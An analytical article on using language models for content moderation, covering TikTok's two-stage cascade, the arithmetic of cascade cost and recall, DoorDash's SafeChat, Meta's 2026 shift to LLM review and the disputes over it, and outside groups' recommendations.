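*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a video moderation system that TikTok has put into production. To reduce cost, the system uses a cascade, in which a cheap model screens every video and passes only some to a more expensive one. Large video platforms receive hundreds of millions of new videos a day. At the rates in Zefr's test, GPT-4o-mini would have cost $17,000 per million videos, so screening 100 million videos a day would cost $1.7 million daily.

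The first stage, the router, keeps a bank of "seed" videos that represent known kinds of violation. Some seeds come from a clustering algorithm and others from annotators. The router converts each new video into a list of numbers, compares it with the seeds, and passes on the videos most similar to them. The router needs no labelled training set, and staff can respond to a new trend by adding a seed.

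The second stage, the ranker, makes the more precise decision. It is a version of LLaVA built on the 7-billion-parameter language model Mistral-7B. It receives visual features from the video and a question about a particular type of violation, and answers "Yes" or "No" in a single token. The system then turns the model's raw values for the two answers, Y and N, into a score:

score = e^Y / (e^Y + e^N)

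If Y is 2 and N is 0, the score is 0.88. Unlike the bare answer, the score lets the platform set a threshold, as it would with an ordinary classifier.

#### Fine-tuning the ranker

TikTok trained the ranker on 300,000 examples, split equally among general questions about images, detailed video captions, and moderation labels. The captions for inappropriate videos pointed out the possible violation. The moderation examples had the same mix of content as the videos that the router passes to the ranker.

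Training on everything at once took about 20 hours on eight A100 graphics cards. Training in two phases, with the moderation labels last, took about as long and gave almost the same accuracy. But after a policy change, engineers only have to repeat the second phase, which takes about half the time.

Wang and colleagues tested the models on 50,000 videos chosen at random from the router's output. "Best F1" is the highest F1 score across all thresholds.

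| Model | ROC AUC | AUPRC | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older multimodal classifier (X-VLM) | 0.653 | 0.308 | 0.368 |
| LLaVA, prompt only | 0.586 | 0.232 | 0.313 |
| LLaVA, further trained on captions | 0.659 | 0.289 | 0.367 |
| LLaVA, fine-tuned with moderation labels | 0.877 | 0.687 | 0.613 |

The fine-tuned model's F1 is 67% higher than the older classifier's, and it needed only 2% as much human-labelled data. But LLaVA with only a prompt did worse than the older classifier. The improvement came from combining a foundation model with labelled examples, so TikTok's ranker is closer to a trained classifier than to a prompted model. Adding a definition of the violation to the fine-tuned model's best prompt lowered its AUPRC slightly, to 0.676, perhaps because the model had already learned the definition from the labels.

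The F1 of 0.613 is low compared with the benchmark scores for single images, but the router had already removed most of the easy harmless videos, and violations were a minority of those that remained. Flagging every video would give an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the share of videos that violate. Any model's best F1 must be at least that high, so LLaVA's 0.313 implies that at most 19% of the test videos were violations.

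#### Live results

TikTok also compared the cascade with its existing system on live traffic for 12 types of violation. The cascade increased the number of automatic moderation actions by 41%, and adding the ranker improved precision by 19%. If both figures have the same baseline, TikTok acted correctly on at least 41% more videos. A lower threshold could also have increased the number of actions, but it would normally have reduced precision.

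The size of the precision gain is less clear, because Wang and colleagues use percentages both for relative changes and for differences in percentage points. If precision was 60% before, a 19% gain could have raised it to either 71% or 79%.

The router filtered out 97.5% of videos without adding delay, and computing costs were 1.5% of the cost of running the large model on every video. It is unclear why costs were below 2.5%, since the ranker still had to process that share of the videos. The two figures may come from different measurements, or the ranker may have cost less per video in the cascade.

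Neither test measured how many violations the router dropped. All the test videos had already passed the router, and the live test measured actions and precision, not recall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may still miss violations. The risk is probably greatest for implicit violations such as subtle misinformation, the cases TikTok wanted a multimodal model to judge. A misleading health video may look like thousands of harmless ones, so a filter that looks for similarity to known violations could easily discard it.

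### The arithmetic of a cascade

Suppose a platform receives a million posts, of which 10,000 violate its policy. Its cheap model costs 1 unit per post and its large model costs 100. If the cheap model passes on 3% of posts, the average cost per post is

1 + 0.03 × 100 = 4 units

instead of the 100 units that the large model would cost alone.

The cheap model has 95% recall, so 9,500 violating posts reach the large model and 500 don't. The large model catches 92% of the violations it receives, or 8,740. Overall recall is therefore

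0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874, or about 87%.

A perfect large model would raise this only to 95%, because the cheap model does not pass on the other 500 violations. A clearer policy or a better prompt for the large model would not recover them. To catch more of them, the platform has to improve the cheap model or pass on more posts. The table below gives some possible settings, assuming the large model's recall stays at 92%.

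| Share passed on | Cheap model's recall | Average cost | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 2 | 64% |
| 3% | 95% | 4 | 87% |
| 10% | 99% | 11 | 91% |
| Everything, with no cheap model | – | 100 | 92% |

With these invented but plausible figures, going from 3% to 10% nearly triples the cost and catches another 4% of violations. That could be worthwhile for threats of violence but wasteful for spam, so a platform may want a different setting for each rule.

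Multiplying the two recalls is correct only if the second was measured on the posts that the first stage passed on. A benchmark would more likely measure the large model's recall on a full range of violations. If that figure is 92%, the large model alone would miss 800 of the 10,000 violations. In the best case, the 500 that the cheap model drops are all among those 800, and overall recall is still 92%. In the worst case, none are, and overall recall falls to 87%. Overall recall depends on how many violations both models miss, so it can't be calculated from two separate benchmark scores.

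A cascade also reduces false positives, because an acceptable post is flagged only if both stages wrongly select it. In the example, 20,500 acceptable posts reach the large model. If it wrongly flags 10% of them, a high rate, the cascade makes 2,050 wrong flags, or 0.2% of all acceptable posts. Precision is then about 81%, even though only 1% of posts violate the policy.

#### Looking for what the first stage dropped

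To measure the cheap model's recall, the platform has to check some of the 970,000 posts the model dropped. Only 500 of these are violations, about one in 1,900, so moderators who read 10,000 at random would find about five. If they found five, the number of dropped violations could plausibly be from 160 to 1,130, and the model's recall from 89% to 98%.

It is cheaper to run the large model on a random 1% of the dropped posts and have people check what it flags. This raises the average cost from 4 units to about 5. It would still miss violations that neither model catches, so the platform also needs some checks done entirely by people and a way for users to report posts.

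### DoorDash's SafeChat

*SafeChat*, a conference talk (Pereira, 2026), describes how DoorDash, a delivery company, reached a similar design by replacing a costly pipeline made only of language models. Fast internal models now handle the obvious cases, and a language model scores the unclear ones on several dimensions. Staff can change the workflow without writing code and can backtest a new rule by running it on past messages to see what it would have done.

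The fast stage in a system like this could be a conventional classifier or one of the small models that follow a written policy. If it can block messages as well as allow them, its mistakes matter in both directions, because a harmless message that it blocks as an obvious case never reaches the language model for more careful judgment.

Delay matters more in chat than in most other moderation because people expect messages to arrive immediately. Suppose the fast model takes 0.05 seconds, the language model takes 2 seconds, and the 3% of messages that are unclear need both. The average delay is 0.11 seconds, but people who send unclear messages wait 2.05 seconds. Reporting only the average would hide these longer waits.

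Pereira reports that the hybrid system cut safety incidents and delay while handling millions of messages a day. Safety incidents are closer to what a company cares about than an F1 score is, but a drop in incidents is harder to attribute to the software. Incidents can also fall because users behave differently, report less, or encounter another new safety measure. Backtesting is also limited, because it shows which past messages a new rule would have flagged but not how users would have responded to the rule.

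### Meta's change in 2026

Meta's case involves far more users and much more disagreement. In January 2025, the company announced that language models would give a second opinion on some content, according to *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (Bernard, 2025). In March 2026, it announced a larger change in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* (Meta, 2026). Over the next few years, it would deploy more advanced AI systems to find and remove severe violations, such as scams and illegal content.

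Meta promised that experts would "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" the systems, OnMSFT reported. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, including those on reports to the police and appeals against disabled accounts. Particle News' *Meta launches global AI support and begins multiyear shift* reports that in Meta's early tests, the new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as before, with over 60% fewer mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had begun to move from testing to deployment.

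By June, language models had replaced about half of all human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta planned to raise this share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that the plan also covers advertisements.

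Others soon used the 90% figure to make much broader claims. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, applies it to staff. *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, from APC, a network of digital-rights groups, applies it to content moderation as a whole. If software handles 90% of review requests for a few types of content, Meta could still need many people for the remaining types and for the cases that take longest.

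A language model that takes over a review request is the second stage of a cascade, because a classifier or a user has already flagged the post. More accurate decisions at that stage can prevent wrongful removals, but they can't find harmful posts that were never flagged. Meta also says its new systems find more violations, so some of them may screen posts directly. Meta hasn't published enough about how posts reach the models for outsiders to tell how much each use contributes.

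#### What employees say

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". They said that the AI systems often fail to understand nuance, especially outside English, and remove posts that the rules allow (Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Users have more trouble getting these mistakes corrected than they used to. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff. One employee who tried to contact colleagues about a problem learned that their teams no longer existed.

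According to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, internal critics had already complained in June that Meta was introducing the models too quickly and that they blocked or hid harmless content.

These employees can see cases and procedures that outsiders can't. But they probably hear mostly about decisions that went wrong, so their accounts can't establish how often that happens. Some may also have lost colleagues or fear for their own jobs. Meta also changed its staffing and its moderation models at the same time. APC notes that the company announced 8,000 job cuts in May, some of them in platform integrity teams. If appeals have become slower or harder to pursue, a lack of staff could be the cause rather than the quality of the models.

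Labelled tests partly support what the employees say about languages. Zefr found that prompted models were generally worse outside English. On Arabic memes, however, the prompted models missed most of the hateful posts and seldom flagged acceptable ones, which is the opposite of the error the employees describe. Meta uses different models and instructions, so neither result applies directly to its system.

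#### What Meta replies

Meta told the Guardian that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and found 10% more actual violations. It added that users can appeal.

Meta had given the same two percentages in June, according to The Decoder. In the meantime, it had been replacing one of its moderation models, telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. New tests may have given the same results, or Meta may have repeated the old ones. Without dates and model names, nobody outside Meta can tell which system the figures describe.

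Meta also hasn't explained how it decided what counted as a mistake. heise online and The Decoder report that the models learned from human reviewers' past decisions. If Meta had used those same decisions as the correct answers in the test, the reviewers could hardly have made more mistakes than the models, so it must have used some other standard, such as the decisions of a panel of senior experts. The statement also doesn't specify whether the 13% covers acceptable posts removed, violating posts left up, or both.

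#### Both accounts could be true

Average results can improve while results for some users get worse. In this invented example, people and models judge the same posts, and people are wrong 10% of the time in every language.

| | Share of decisions | Human error rate | Model error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages the model handles well | 80% | 10% | 7% |
| Other languages | 20% | 10% | 15.5% |
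| All | 100% | 10% | 8.7% |

The model makes 13% fewer mistakes overall, as Meta says, but over 50% more in the second group, which would be consistent with the employees' complaints. Reviewing more posts can also increase the number of mistakes. If cheaper review led Meta to judge 2,000 posts where people used to judge 1,000, mistakes would rise from 100 to 174 even though the error rate had fallen.

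To check Meta's claim, outsiders would need a random sample of decisions from a stated period, with the language, policy and model version for each. Experts would have to judge the posts without knowing whether a person or a model made the original decision, and count wrongful removals and misses separately. The sample should also include posts that nobody flagged. Distinguishing an error rate of 8.7% from one of 10% would take roughly 8,000 decisions by people and 8,000 by models. This would be little work for Meta in English, but repeating it for dozens of languages would take considerable work.

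Testing the employees' account would require more data. Meta could publish how long appeals take and how many succeed in each language, before and after the change. It could also compare regions or types of content that moved to AI at different times but lost similar numbers of staff, which would help separate the effect of the models from the effect of the job cuts. Appeal figures alone would not be enough, since people can stop appealing because decisions have improved or because they no longer expect an answer.

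### What outside groups want

Three organisations have taken positions on this shift. The first is the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, gives the co-chairs' response to the March announcement. The co-chairs welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and better moderation in languages with little training data. They also asked for independent oversight and urged Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

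The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) opened a consultation in October on industry-wide guidance. The consultation covers how companies should route posts, when they should send them to human reviewers, and how they should handle appeals and audits. EFF published eight recommendations in July, and CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism online, published five in response to the consultation.

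| | Human review | Appeals | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | Asks how to route difficult cases to people | Asks how to make appeals and reviews more transparent | Wants Meta to publish test and red-team results |
| EFF | Automation should help moderators, not replace them | People should decide promptly, and users should be able to add context | Companies should state when and how they use automation |
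| CyberWell | Clear paths to human review for complex cases, especially after violent incidents | Regular reporting on appeals | Regular reporting on performance and error rates |

#### Human review

EFF argues for the largest human role in review, with software flagging and prioritising posts while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. It recognises that automation can spare moderators from disturbing material, and says it is still uncertain whether AI will make moderation more precise.

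The available evidence supports using human reviewers for difficult posts, but not for every post. Zefr's reviewers made fewer errors than any of the six models, though the test used their own labels, and human review cost about 39 times as much as the cheaper models. In a cascade, platforms can afford people only at the end, so CyberWell's request for clear escalation paths is more practical than general human review. But escalation works only if the earlier stages recognise which cases are difficult. One of CyberWell's examples is an AI video of Hitler dancing at Auschwitz, which uses a juice box emoji to mean Jews because "juice" and "Jews" sound similar (CyberWell's submission to the Board, 2026). A text filter could classify the caption as harmless with high confidence, and a rule that escalates only uncertain cases would then leave the video up.

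The submission also warns about comments, usernames and audio, as well as uneven enforcement against accounts with many followers. A better language model won't fix these problems if the platform never sends it the username or exempts large accounts from its decisions. CyberWell also recommends that platforms work with subject-matter experts. It may benefit if they do, because it is developing datasets and evaluation tools, but the advice is reasonable given how often annotators and models have misread coded language.

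#### Appeals

EFF's recommendation that people decide appeals has good support. A model that decides both the original case and the appeal is likely to repeat its mistake, and the low number of reversals would then make the system look accurate. A different model would be a better check, but models trained on the same past decisions can share errors. Meta's promise to keep people deciding appeals against disabled accounts meets only part of EFF's recommendation, since most users who appeal have lost a post, not an account.

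Letting users add context may be at least as important, because a moderator or a model often can't judge a war-film still or a reclaimed slur from the post alone. Appeals are a practical way for users to add that context, although they can lie about it.

#### Disclosure

The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's system, so it may be able to check claims that other outsiders can't. Its report will be most useful if it includes error rates by language and type of content. If it gives only conclusions, readers will have to take them on trust.

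EFF wants platforms to audit their own systems and those of outside vendors regularly for bias, especially for languages with little data, marginalised groups and conflict zones. The 2024 audit of commercial services supports this, since Amazon's service had low error rates on two datasets but the largest bias between groups of the five services. The error rates CyberWell requests would help readers interpret Meta's averages if Meta reported the rates separately for each language.

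Neither EFF, in its eight recommendations, nor CyberWell, in its five, specifically asks platforms to check a random sample of the posts that no system or user flagged. Without this check, a platform could publish detailed error rates for every decision it made and still leave out the 500 violations that its first stage dropped.
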